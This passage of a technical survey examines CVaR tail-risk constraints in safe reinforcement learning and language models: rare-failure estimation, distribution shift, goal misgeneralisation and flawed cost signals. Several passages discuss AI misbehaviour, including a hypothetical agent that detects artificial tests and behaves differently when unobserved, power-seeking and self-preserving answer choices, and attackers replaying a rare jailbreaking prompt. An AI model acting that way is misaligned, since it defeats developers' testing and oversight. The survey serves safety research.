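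In the speed-limit tasks, an episode can cost at most 1,000. If a runner has no cost in 200 test episodes, the formula gives an upper limit of 150 at α = 0.1, six times the budget of 25. Bringing the limit down to 25 takes 1,200 episodes with no cost, or 120,000 at α = 0.001. More refined bounds would be tighter for some distributions, but they all need the cap or some other assumption about the tail. Designers can always cap the score a cost model gives a response, which makes the formula usable but doesn't cap the harm the response can do.

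### Training exploits errors in the estimate

These calculations apply to one fixed policy. Training compares many policies and keeps those with low estimated risk, which favours policies whose risk is underestimated by chance. Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2011) studied this problem in portfolio selection and called CVaR "coherent but fragile", because optimisation magnifies errors in estimating CVaR.

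Suppose developers have five policies, each with a 1% chance of a catastrophe that costs 1,000. Each has a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1, four times the budget. Each also has a 37% chance of getting through 100 test episodes without a catastrophe, so there is a 90% chance that at least one of the five does. If the developers test all five and deploy one that passes, they will usually deploy an unsafe policy with a measured CVaR of 0. Gradient training searches over far more than five candidates.

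Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula has a similar bias. With sampled costs, the threshold ν minimises the expression for that sample rather than for the true distribution, so the estimated CVaR is on average no higher than the true one. Minimising over the policy as well lowers the estimate further, without necessarily lowering the risk.

A fresh test after training removes the selection effect, as long as the developers don't also use it to choose among policies. Tetteh and Fleming's test of finished policies works this way. But a fresh test can only show that a policy failed, and it can't supply the tail examples that training lacked. RA-RLHF's toxicity training selected the worst 26 of 128 responses at α = 0.2. At α = 0.001, it would need batches of 26,000 responses to select the same number.

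### Extrapolating from milder failures

Extreme value theory gives a way to estimate the far tail from bad outcomes that are slightly less extreme but more common. Insurers face a similar problem when they prepare for a flood worse than any on record. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold *u* approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The Pareto distribution has two parameters, a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail.

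Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use this result to train policies. They run a batch of episodes, pick a threshold, fit the two parameters to the excess costs, and compute CVaR from the fitted curve:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right),\qquad s=\frac{P(C>u)}{\alpha}.$$

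This formula applies when ξ is between 0 and 1. When ξ is 0, it becomes *u* + σ(1 + ln *s*). The ratio *s* measures how far the estimate extrapolates beyond the data. If 5% of episodes exceed the threshold and α is 0.001, *s* is 50.

The threshold must be high enough that the excesses follow the Pareto form, but low enough to leave sufficient excesses to fit. The algorithm tries 20 thresholds, from the 79th to the 98th percentile, and uses statistical tests to find the lowest one above which the Pareto form fits acceptably. If none qualifies, it goes back to averaging the worst observed costs.

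In a controlled experiment at α = 0.002, Davar and colleagues simulated 2,000 costs per training step, so an ordinary tail average could use only four of them. The extreme-value method approached the best policy faster, and its advantage grew as the tail became heavier. This was an ideal case for the method, because they drew the costs from a generalised Pareto distribution.

The next experiment used a more realistic problem, in which a bank has sold a stock option and must decide how much of one of its risks to hedge when hedging is expensive. In a brute-force calculation with a million simulations for each candidate, the best choice at α = 0.001 was to hedge about 60% of that risk. The extreme-value method came closer to this than ordinary averaging did, especially when each training step had only 1,000 simulations and so one tail outcome on average, but neither method converged on the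 right answer.

Both experiments trained a policy with a single parameter. The method estimates each gradient by changing one parameter at a time and running a new batch of episodes for each change, so GPT-2, with its 117 million parameters, would need 117 million extra batches for every update. Davar and colleagues say that neural networks would need a different version. The algorithm also minimises CVaR rather than keeping it within a budget, although the same estimate could be used in a constraint.

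The extrapolation is sensitive to ξ, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. Suppose that 5% of episodes exceed a threshold of 20, by 10 on average. With ξ = 0, the formula gives a CVaR of 69 at α = 0.001. With ξ = 0.5 and the same average excess, it gives 151. A test of 100 episodes would contain about five episodes above the threshold, far too few to tell these two values of ξ apart.

More seriously, the method assumes that the worst failures continue the pattern of the milder ones. That is reasonable for speeding, where driving 30 km/h over the limit is a more extreme version of driving 10 over. But a coding agent that occasionally writes untidy code and, once in 100,000 tasks, deletes a database has two separate problems. The untidy code contains no information about the deletions, so a smooth curve fitted to it will give a precise but wrong estimate of how often they happen.

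### Forecasting from a model's own probabilities

Unlike a robot, a language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce, so testers can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer was even when the model refused. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a prompt leads to an unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. A hundred prompts that fail to produce dangerous instructions look identical if testers record only success or failure, but their elicitation probabilities may range from one in a thousand to one in a billion.

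Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln *Q*(*n*) often falls as a power of *n*, which extreme value theory gives some reason to expect. They fit this power law to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extend it to larger *n*. For example, if *Q*(100) is 10<sup>−8</sup> and *Q*(1,000) is 10<sup>−6</sup>, the exponent of 10 shrinks in size by a quarter with each tenfold increase in *n*. The forecast is then about 10<sup>−4.5</sup> for *Q*(10,000) and 10<sup>−3.4</sup> for *Q*(100,000).

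They tested this mainly on Claude models from 2024, with prompts designed to obtain instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fitted one curve to all the prompts, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time. The tail method underestimated it 34% of the time, which is still a lot for a safety test.

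Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to calculate but misses every other wording. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled each prompt at least 100 times and checked whether a key term appeared in the answers. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would produce the term more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions, and their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. Answers to those questions may not reflect what a model would do when free to act.

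Jones and colleagues don't estimate CVaR, but when a harm is all-or-nothing, its probability is enough to calculate CVaR. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one answer. That chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause a failure, because small chances add up over many prompts.

The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. Jones and colleagues expect them to extend to billions of prompts, but in one set of experiments the forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew as they extended further. The method also requires testers to name the behaviour in advance and to draw test prompts from the same population as the deployment prompts, so it cannot account for situations absent from testing.

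### Searching for failures

Testers can also search for failures deliberately, as Uesato and colleagues (2018) did with simulated driving and humanoid agents. They used the failures of earlier, weaker versions of an agent to predict which situations would cause the final version to fail, then tested it in those situations. This finds failures much sooner than random testing when the versions fail in similar ways, but it can miss a weakness that only the final version has.

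A search finds examples and doesn't by itself reveal how common they are. Importance sampling connects the two. If ordinary inputs *x* have probability *p*(*x*) and the search draws them with probability *q*(*x*), then

$$P(\text{failure})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x\ \text{causes a failure}\}\right],$$

where the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose that one ordinary input in a million causes a failure, but one in ten of the inputs from the search does. If all the failures found have the same weight, that weight is 1/100,000. A thousand runs then produce about 100 failures and an estimate that is typically within about 10% of the truth, where plain sampling would need about 100 million runs.

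The saving depends on the search reaching every important kind of failure. If the search misses one kind, the estimate omits it but may still look precise. Jones and colleagues add that a search may explore the wrong kinds of input, get stuck, or find failures too rare to matter in deployment.

### Estimating rare outputs without finding one

Some failures may be practically impossible to find. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), they ask whether knowledge of a network's internal workings could similarly be used to estimate the probability of a failure without finding an example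 of it.

They used small language models with one, two and four layers. For each of eight kinds of random input, they selected 256 tokens that the model ranked first with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities using about 4.3 billion runs per input type, but gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

Two methods use importance sampling, with gradients guiding the search towards inputs that produce the target token. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), does not need to find such an input. It records the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes that the parts are also independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recorded activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and QLD counts how many of these would produce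 the target token.

Both importance-sampling methods, which search for the rare output, beat QLD, which doesn't. QLD beat a simple bell-curve extrapolation, which was barely better than guessing the same value for every token. Wu and Hilton remain interested in QLD because developers could use it to train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to training on the failures found, which developers already do, but with QLD it could reduce failures that nobody has found.

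In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused the models and inputs from Wu and Hilton's comparison and found a weakness in it. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no examples and estimated the probability as zero, a dangerous error in a safety test. Wu and Hilton had corrected the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. QLD avoided zeros and tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

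Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of artificial activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies and slightly alters them, and repeats until some produce it. If one in ten is kept each round for nine rounds, the estimated probability is one in a billion. The artificial activations come from a distribution fitted to real ones, so this method too depends on an assumption about the tail. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average than QLD's but more scattered. Some were far too low where the fitted distribution was wrong.

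Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. When both errors counted about equally, the new method matched or beat QLD. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that people checking for catastrophic risks may prefer QLD for that reason.

All of this concerns single tokens from very small models, whereas a catastrophic failure would more likely involve a long response or a series of actions. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Angell and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to this case. The method alters a model's activations to make harmful responses more common, then uses importance sampling to estimate how often the unaltered model would give them. This needs far fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the unaltered model, but it covers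 only one prompt at a time.

The Alignment Research Center has meanwhile moved to simpler networks. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a shift in 2025 to a more concrete goal, outperforming random sampling at understanding what networks produce. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, presents the underlying conjecture that an algorithm using a network's structure can estimate whatever sampling can, at least as well. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that outperform sampling, including for rare outputs, without running the network on any particular input. But these networks have random weights and no training. Training creates structure that could make the calculation much harder, and a model's dangerous behaviour would be part of that structure.

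*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's eventual plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. If this worked, it would remove the need for millions of trials. But training would favour models whose risk the estimator understates, the same problem that Lim and colleagues found in portfolios. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate during such training. The comparisons by Wu and Hilton and by Parulekar and Liu don't test for this, since they used models that had already finished training.

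## Does the constraint still hold when deployment differs from training?

Every method of estimating the tail assumes that deployment draws situations from the same distribution as the tests. In practice, users ask different questions, floors are more slippery than in the simulator, and some people attack the system. A CVaR constraint protects against moderate changes in how often familiar situations occur, but it gives little protection against someone who can produce a rare situation at will, and none against situations that were impossible in training.

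### CVaR as a worst-case average

CVaR has a second definition, equivalent to the first, which concerns changes in the distribution. Let *P* be the distribution of episodes in training and *Q* some other distribution. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[C]\ :\ Q(\omega)\le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,P(\omega)\ \text{for every episode }\omega\Big\}.$$

CVaR, the average cost over the worst α fraction of episodes, is also the highest average cost that can result from changing how likely each episode is, provided no episode becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before. The average rises most if the costliest episodes become 1/α times as likely, until no probability is left for the others. Those episodes made up the worst α fraction before the change, so the new average is CVaR. In the example where a tenth of episodes cost 100 and the rest nothing, if the bad episodes become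 ten times as likely, every episode is bad and the average becomes 100.

A policy with a CVaR of at most *d* at α = 0.1 therefore keeps its mean cost within *d* under any shift that makes no episode more than ten times as likely. Suppose a delivery robot met ice in a tenth of its training episodes and then has to work through a winter in which there is always ice. Its mean cost that winter will still be at most 25 if that was its CVaR budget. Under a mean-cost constraint with the same budget, it could be 250. The designers don't have to predict that ice will be the problem, because the guarantee covers every shift of this size at once. (The smaller mean budget of α*d* would give the same guarantee.)

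For language models, this protection depends on which CVaR the designers limit. In the earlier example of one bad prompt in 100, the pooled CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10, which is what the mean cost would be if users sent that prompt ten times as often. The average of the per-prompt CVaRs stays at 1, because it accounts for changes in how the model responds to each prompt but not in which prompts people send.

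### Errors in a simulator

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, carried this result over to decisions made in sequence. Their adversary changes the probabilities of what happens next at every step, and the changes multiply along the episode. If δ<sub>t</sub> is the factor by which the adversary changes the probability of the transition that occurs at step *t*, the rule is

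$$\delta_1\times\delta_2\times\cdots\times\delta_T\ \le\ \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.1, the adversary could make one slip ten times as likely, or each of two successive slips about three times as likely. The highest average cost it can cause within this limit is again the CVaR. So if a simulator's errors stay within the same limit, a policy trained in it will have an average cost in the real world no higher than its CVaR in the simulator.

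Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, turn the theorem into a training method by training a second network as the adversary. They prove that if both networks reach the equilibrium of the game between them, the agent's policy has the best possible CVaR. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on the same connection.

The algorithm that Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed for finding such policies can fail to find the best one. It tracks the current risk level, which changes as the adversary uses its budget, and picks the best action for each level. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the resulting policy is suboptimal, however finely the algorithm divides the risk levels. The algorithm effectively lets the agent choose its actions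 after seeing how the adversary has divided its budget between situations, whereas a real policy has to commit first. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) shows that the value the algorithm computes for a policy can be better than the policy's true CVaR. In a safety application, the computed tail risk could therefore be within the limit while the true tail risk exceeds it. The theorem itself still holds, and methods that track accumulated cost, such as Chow and Ghavamzadeh's, remain valid.

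Chow, Tamar and colleagues also tested their policies on perturbed maps. In 400 runs, a policy that minimised average cost failed more than 120 times, and a CVaR policy failed five times. The CVaR policy may have failed less often because its cautious route left enough room for small errors in the map. The theorem may not explain the difference, because its bound doesn't cover crashes that had zero probability on the original map, such as a crash into an obstacle that a perturbation put in a free space.

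### Where the protection stops

The bound applies to the mean cost after the shift, and the tail can be much worse. Take the policy with a catastrophe costing 1,000 in 0.25% of episodes, whose CVaR at α = 0.1 is exactly 25. If a shift makes the catastrophe ten times as likely, the mean cost becomes 25, as promised, but the worst tenth of episodes now averages 250. In general, if a shift multiplies likelihoods by at most *r*, then

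$$\mathrm{CVaR}^{Q}_{\alpha}(C)\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}^{P}_{\alpha/r}(C).$$

To keep the worst tenth of deployed episodes within budget after a tenfold shift, designers would have to constrain the worst hundredth in training.

An attacker can also make a situation far more likely than the limit allows. At α = 0.1, the constraint covers a situation that arises in one training episode in 10,000 becoming as common as one in 1,000. Someone who discovers that a prompt this rare makes a language model misbehave can send it every time, a 10,000-fold increase. Covering that would require an α of 0.0001, which brings back the difficulties of measuring a very small tail.

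CVaR multiplies an event's probability by at most 1/α, so a situation with zero probability in training gets zero weight, however small α is. Godbout and Durand note that CVaR's reweighting affects only events with nonzero probability, and the adversary in *ACREL* can likewise only change the odds among states the agent could already reach. A constraint on the worst possible training episode would not cover such a situation either.

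A policy can still satisfy the bound in some new situations, because the bound concerns the distribution of costs. A robot that has never seen a green carpet stays within it if green carpets lead to the same costs as grey ones. That depends on how the policy generalises, which can't be inferred from its training CVaR.

Small errors at each step can also exceed the limit over a long episode. If every step of a harmful sequence is 5% more likely in reality than in the simulator, the whole sequence is more than ten times as likely after 48 steps. Over 1,000 steps, a uniform error would have to stay below about 0.23% per step to remain within the limit. Errors often partly cancel, because making one transition more likely makes others less likely, but they don't always cancel enough. Suppose a robot slips on 1% of steps in simulation and 2% in reality. Over 1,000 steps, a typical real run contains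 about 20 slips, and such a run is about 50 times as likely in reality as in the simulator. The guarantee then no longer applies, though the robot may still cope well.

### Tests under changed conditions

Ying and colleagues tested this kind of robustness in 2022 with CPPO, an algorithm that maximises return while constraining its CVaR. They trained simulated robots at a standard body mass, then changed the mass or added random noise to the robots' observations. Every method did worse as the disturbance grew, but CPPO achieved higher returns than the others in several tasks, especially Swimmer and Hopper.

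CPPO's advantage under disturbance is hard to attribute to the constraint. CPPO was already ahead without disturbance, with a best return of 3,145 on Hopper against 2,726 for PPO, the standard algorithm it extends. Two other methods lost little return under disturbance, mainly because their returns were already low. The tests measured average return, and CPPO resets its limit during training based on the worst recent episodes, so there was no fixed constraint to test in the new conditions.

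Ying and colleagues also derive a bound that, unlike the likelihood-ratio limit, allows for transitions that had zero probability in training. The change in average return is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\times D\times V,$$

where γ is the discount factor, *D* is the largest change in transition probabilities (measured by total variation distance), and *V* is the gap in expected future return between the best and worst situations. With γ = 0.99 and a change of only 1%, the bound is nearly twice *V*, too loose to guarantee much. CPPO doesn't control *V* directly either. It constrains the CVaR of returns as a more practical substitute.

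A medical simulation shows more clearly how a constraint satisfied in training can fail in deployment. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used eight algorithms that limit mean cost to train agents to recommend insulin doses and meals for people with diabetes. They trained each policy on one simulated patient, then tested it on nine others and extended the episodes from one day to seven.

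On the training patients, seven of the algorithms kept blood glucose in the target range for 83% to 89% of the time on average. Their average scores also met the example safety requirements that Kwon and colleagues give, more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. On new patients, all seven failed both requirements, and time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. (The eighth algorithm did badly on everyone.)

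None of these algorithms used CVaR, so the experiment doesn't test a tail constraint directly. But CVaR's guarantee wouldn't have covered this shift, because with only one patient in training, every other patient's physiology had zero probability in the training data. The worst tenth of the training patient's days may look nothing like an ordinary day for someone with a different sensitivity to insulin.

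The broadest recent comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 methods designed for robustness under 273 perturbation settings, including noisy observations, altered physics and delayed actions. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups got much worse as the perturbations grew. The kind of perturbation a method was designed for didn't reliably predict where it would do well, so developers can't safely choose a method by its stated purpose.

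### When the training tail is already perfect

A constraint on the training tail can fail even when deployment involves the same kinds of situations as training. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studied image and text classifiers that learn misleading shortcuts. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear against water, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

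They tried to fix this by minimising the average loss of whichever group was doing worst. This is closely related to constraining CVaR, because a group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data can't have an average loss above CVaR<sub>α</sub>. A CVaR constraint at α = 0.01 would therefore also limit the average loss on waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the images.

Large neural networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. When they do, the loss is close to zero in every group, and so is CVaR at every α. The constraint is then satisfied, its multiplier falls to zero, and nothing pushes the network to stop relying on the background. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

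| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA (hair colour) | MultiNLI (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Worst-group loss, standard settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Worst-group loss, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, worst-group training helped on the bird images but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training before the networks could fit all the training data, worst-group training helped a great deal on all three. A strong penalty on large network weights had a similar effect on the image data. Average accuracy was at most a few points lower than with standard training.

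Developers can get a more reliable estimate of tail risk by computing CVaR on episodes that the model hasn't trained on. A simulator that generates a new layout for each episode provides these automatically. Fine-tuning a language model repeatedly on one fixed set of prompts is riskier, because the model may learn safe answers to those prompts without becoming safer on similar ones.

### Learning the wrong goal

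A policy can also meet its constraint on fresh training episodes because it has learned a rule that happens to work there. Suppose a household robot's cost signal correctly penalizes breaking things, and all the fragile objects in its training homes are on tables. The robot may learn to keep clear of tables. Its CVaR in those homes is then zero at every α, but in a home with vases on the floor it will still avoid the tables and run over the vases.

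In goal misgeneralisation, an agent that earned a high reward in training still acts capably in a new setting, but apparently pursues a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) distinguishes this from a loss of competence. The paper demonstrates goal misgeneralisation with agents trained on Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically to encourage robust behaviour. The agents still failed in slightly modified versions of the games.

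*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the distinction matters for the choice of remedy. A more accurate model of the world should reduce an agent's failures of competence, but it could make a misdirected agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. The paper also cites a speculative example from Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). InstructGPT, an early language model fine-tuned with human feedback, competently answered questions that its developers hadn't meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned the wrong goal from an adequate training signal.

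A tail constraint can help if training includes some situations that separate the right goal from the wrong one. Suppose the robot causes damage costing 1,000 whenever a vase is on the floor. If this happens in 1% of training homes, the robot's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, which exceeds a budget of 25, even though its mean cost is only 10. If it happens in one home in 10,000, the CVaR is 1, and both the CVaR and the mean are within the budget.

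The hardest case would be a policy that can tell training from deployment and behaves differently in each. For example, a language-model agent might detect that the files in a test look artificial. Its cost could be zero in every training episode, so more tests of the same kind would only add false confidence. To find the problem, developers would need tests that the agent can't distinguish from real use.

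### Guarding against a wider range of shifts

One reply to these objections is to protect against more distributions than CVaR does. Entropic value at risk (EVaR), which Hau and colleagues also study, is the worst average cost over all distributions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution is at most ln(1/α). At the same α, EVaR covers every shift that CVaR covers. It also covers some shifts that make a few episodes far more than 1/α times as likely, because it limits only the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

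The difference is large for rare events. At α = 0.1, CVaR allows for a one-in-10,000 situation becoming as common as one in 1,000, while EVaR allows for it occurring in about 32% of episodes, enough to begin to account for a determined attacker.

But an EVaR constraint may be too strict to use. If a catastrophe has a loss of 1,000 and the limit is 25, CVaR at α = 0.1 permits a catastrophe probability of 0.25%, while EVaR at the same level permits about one in 10<sup>42</sup>. No test could confirm a probability that low, and for many tasks no policy could achieve it. EVaR still does not account for events that had zero probability in training.

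Designers could allow for new situations by assuming that some fraction of deployed episodes could have any outcome. If an episode's cost can reach 1,000 and 5% of episodes are arbitrary, those episodes alone could add 50 to the mean cost, twice the budget, whatever the policy does. To do better, designers have to make assumptions about which new situations are plausible and how the policy would behave in them. Sagawa and colleagues similarly note that very general sets of shifts can produce pessimistic models prepared for implausible cases, so they used named groups.

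### Adding stress scenarios to training

If designers can name a dangerous situation, they can include it in training more often than it would naturally occur. By the second definition of CVaR, it should make up at least a fraction α of training episodes. Then, even if deployment consists only of that situation, no episode becomes more than 1/α times as likely as in training, and a satisfied constraint keeps the mean cost within *d*. For a known attack on a language model, raising its share of training prompts from one in 10,000 to one in ten would give this guarantee at α = 0.1.

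If each scenario makes up a tenth of training, ten scenarios would leave no room for ordinary episodes. A separate constraint for each scenario would avoid this. The guarantee also covers only the scenarios the designers included, and an attacker can look for others.

More varied training may still help with unlisted situations, if the agent learns a more general rule. Langosco and colleagues found that greater diversity could reduce goal misgeneralisation. However, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents in simple grid worlds still learned wrong goals under domain randomisation, which trains them on randomly varied environments for the best average result. The paper recommends minimising the agent's largest regret across environments, where regret is the gap between its expected return and the best achievable one. Rare environments then count as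 much as common ones, and environments that are hard for every policy don't dominate. Regret-based training methods were more robust in the experiments, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises the largest regret. Like domain randomisation, they can only use environments that the simulator can produce.

### Checking behaviour during use

Designers can also add a safeguard that works during deployment. Kwon and colleagues gave their diabetes agents a "shield", a separate model that forecasts a patient's glucose over the next two hours for each candidate action. The model adjusts to each patient using recent readings, and the shield makes actions with dangerous forecasts much less likely. For Type 2 patients with insulin pumps, it raised the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range by about 14 percentage points for two of the algorithms, to 93% and 95%.

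The shield's guarantee depends on its forecasts. It uses a lower limit of 80 mg/dL instead of the clinical limit of 70 to allow for forecast error. If at most 5% of forecasts overestimate glucose by more than 10 mg/dL, an action that the shield permits keeps glucose above 70 over the forecast period with at least 95% probability. The forecasts must be that accurate for the new patient, so distribution shift can still undermine the guarantee by making them less accurate. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress may make the forecasts wrong. The shield also helped less for patients without pumps, and made glucose more variable under three of the algorithms.

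Finally, developers can re-estimate the tail from deployed episodes, without assuming anything about how training and deployment differ. This works well for frequent, mild harms. If a robot starts exceeding its budget in a fifth of episodes instead of a twentieth, developers will notice within a few hundred episodes and can withdraw or retrain it.

The evidence that a constraint on catastrophes no longer holds consists of the catastrophes it was supposed to prevent. Suppose a shift raises the probability of a catastrophe from 0.25% to 2.5% per episode. Developers would then expect three catastrophes in 120 episodes, whereas at the old rate the chance of at least three would be below 0.4%. After three catastrophes, they could be fairly sure that something had changed. A gradual release limits how many people are exposed before developers detect the change, but it also slows the collection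 of evidence.

Developers of language models can get some of this evidence before release by running a new model on prompts that users sent to an earlier one and scoring the responses. However, these prompts don't include the attacks that people will invent for the new model. The approach is also less informative for agents, because developers can't tell from a recording how a company's computer systems would have responded to actions the earlier agent never took.

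## What if the cost signal omits or underprices the harm?

A CVaR constraint limits the tail of *C*, and *C* contains only what the designers' cost signal records. Even when deployment matches training and developers know the distribution of *C* exactly, the harm that people care about may be much worse. Let *H* be that true cost, so that *C* is a proxy for it. Because CVaR is coherent, the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks, which gives

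$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(H)\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(H-C).$$

The last term averages the error *H* − *C* over the α fraction of episodes in which *C* is furthest below *H*. Satisfying the constraint therefore guarantees only that the tail risk of *H* is at most *d* plus this term. The term can be large even if the proxy's average error is small. If *C* is never above *H* and is 5 below it on average, the term can reach 50 at α = 0.1, even if training did not steer the policy towards the errors.

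### Harms missing from the cost

An omitted harm has a cost of 0. If a robot's cost signal counts only collisions with walls, an episode in which the robot breaks a vase but hits no walls has the same cost as a perfect one. The breakage adds nothing to the tail cost, and neither a smaller α nor a longer test would change that.

The cost signal in four of the benchmarks' running tasks omits falls, which is a mild case of this problem. According to *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), these tasks give a cost of 1 for each step above the speed limit, and a fall ends the episode without adding to the cost. A robot that falls at the start of every episode can therefore have a CVaR of 0, so the CVaR constraint would do nothing to prevent falls even if they were catastrophic. The reward does discourage falls, with a bonus for each step the robot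 stays upright, but training maximises the average return, and a rare fall has little effect on that average.

### Harms with too low a price

When cost accumulates step by step, a catastrophe that ends the episode can add little to the total. Suppose the budget is 25, each step with a violation adds 1, and the catastrophe ends the episode after one step. The total cost is then 1. Even if every episode ends this way, CVaR is 1 at every risk level, and the policy also satisfies the almost-sure constraint. In the running tasks, a robot that breaks the speed limit on every step and falls after 25 steps has a cost of 25, which is within budget. If it stayed upright for all 1,000 steps, its cost would be 1,000.

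The constraint restricts an all-or-nothing catastrophe only if its assigned cost exceeds *d*, and a cost slightly above *d* helps little. With α = 0.1 and *d* = 25, a catastrophe assigned a cost of 30 could still happen in 8.3% of episodes. Limiting it to one episode in a million would require a cost of 2.5 million. A critic may have trouble learning from costs that range from 1 to 2.5 million, so it may be better to give the catastrophe its own constraint.

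A cost can also be too low because a learned model predicts it badly. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) separates this from omission, where the hazard is absent from the specification. Better data can correct a bad prediction but can't add a harm that nobody specified.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example of a bad prediction that the multiplier λ can't correct. An agent chooses between a safe action, with a reward and cost of 0, and an unsafe one, with a reward and cost of 1. The budget is 0. The cost model's training data doesn't include the unsafe event, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions, and the agent picks the unsafe one for its reward. The measured cost exceeds the budget, so λ rises at every update. But λ multiplies a predicted cost of 0 for both actions, so the agent keeps choosing the unsafe one however large λ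 becomes.

### Harms that a classifier scores as safe

With language models, the cost model may miss a harm it is supposed to detect. The harmful response then gets a low cost and falls below VaR, so a method that trains only on the measured tail discards it. RA-RLHF's toxicity training, for instance, ended up using 26 of every 128 responses, and a harmful response with a good score would be among the other 102. Training on the average would use that response, but its good score could make the model more likely to produce it.

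Mistakenly assigning high costs to harmless responses can be just as disruptive. These responses can fill the tail, much as hard prompts can, so that a harmful response with a lower cost has no effect on CVaR. Training also moves the model away from the harmless responses, perhaps by teaching it to refuse ordinary medical questions.

With a yes-or-no classifier, false alarms can make the constraint useless. CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average cost of the worst tenth of responses, so once a tenth of responses are false alarms, CVaR is 1 whether the model is perfectly safe or dangerous.

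### How designers define costs

Most costs in the control benchmarks record whether a violation happened and for how long, but not how bad it was. In the speed-limit tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a robot that barely exceeds the limit for 30 steps accumulates more cost than one that doubles it for 20 steps. In other tasks, agents incur costs for touching pillars, entering hazardous areas or crossing walls.

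In *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, the cost can grow as an agent goes deeper into a hazardous area or rises further above a height limit. The costs for speeding, leaving the permitted region and touching the ground with a restricted limb are still binary.

Harm is easiest to grade when there is an obvious physical quantity to measure. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) trains agents under a CVaR constraint on their actual speed instead of the benchmark's yes-or-no cost. For navigation, it uses a cost of 0 or 1 again because it has no comparable quantity to measure. Designers could grade collisions by the force of impact, but they would still have to decide how much worse a hard impact is than a soft one.

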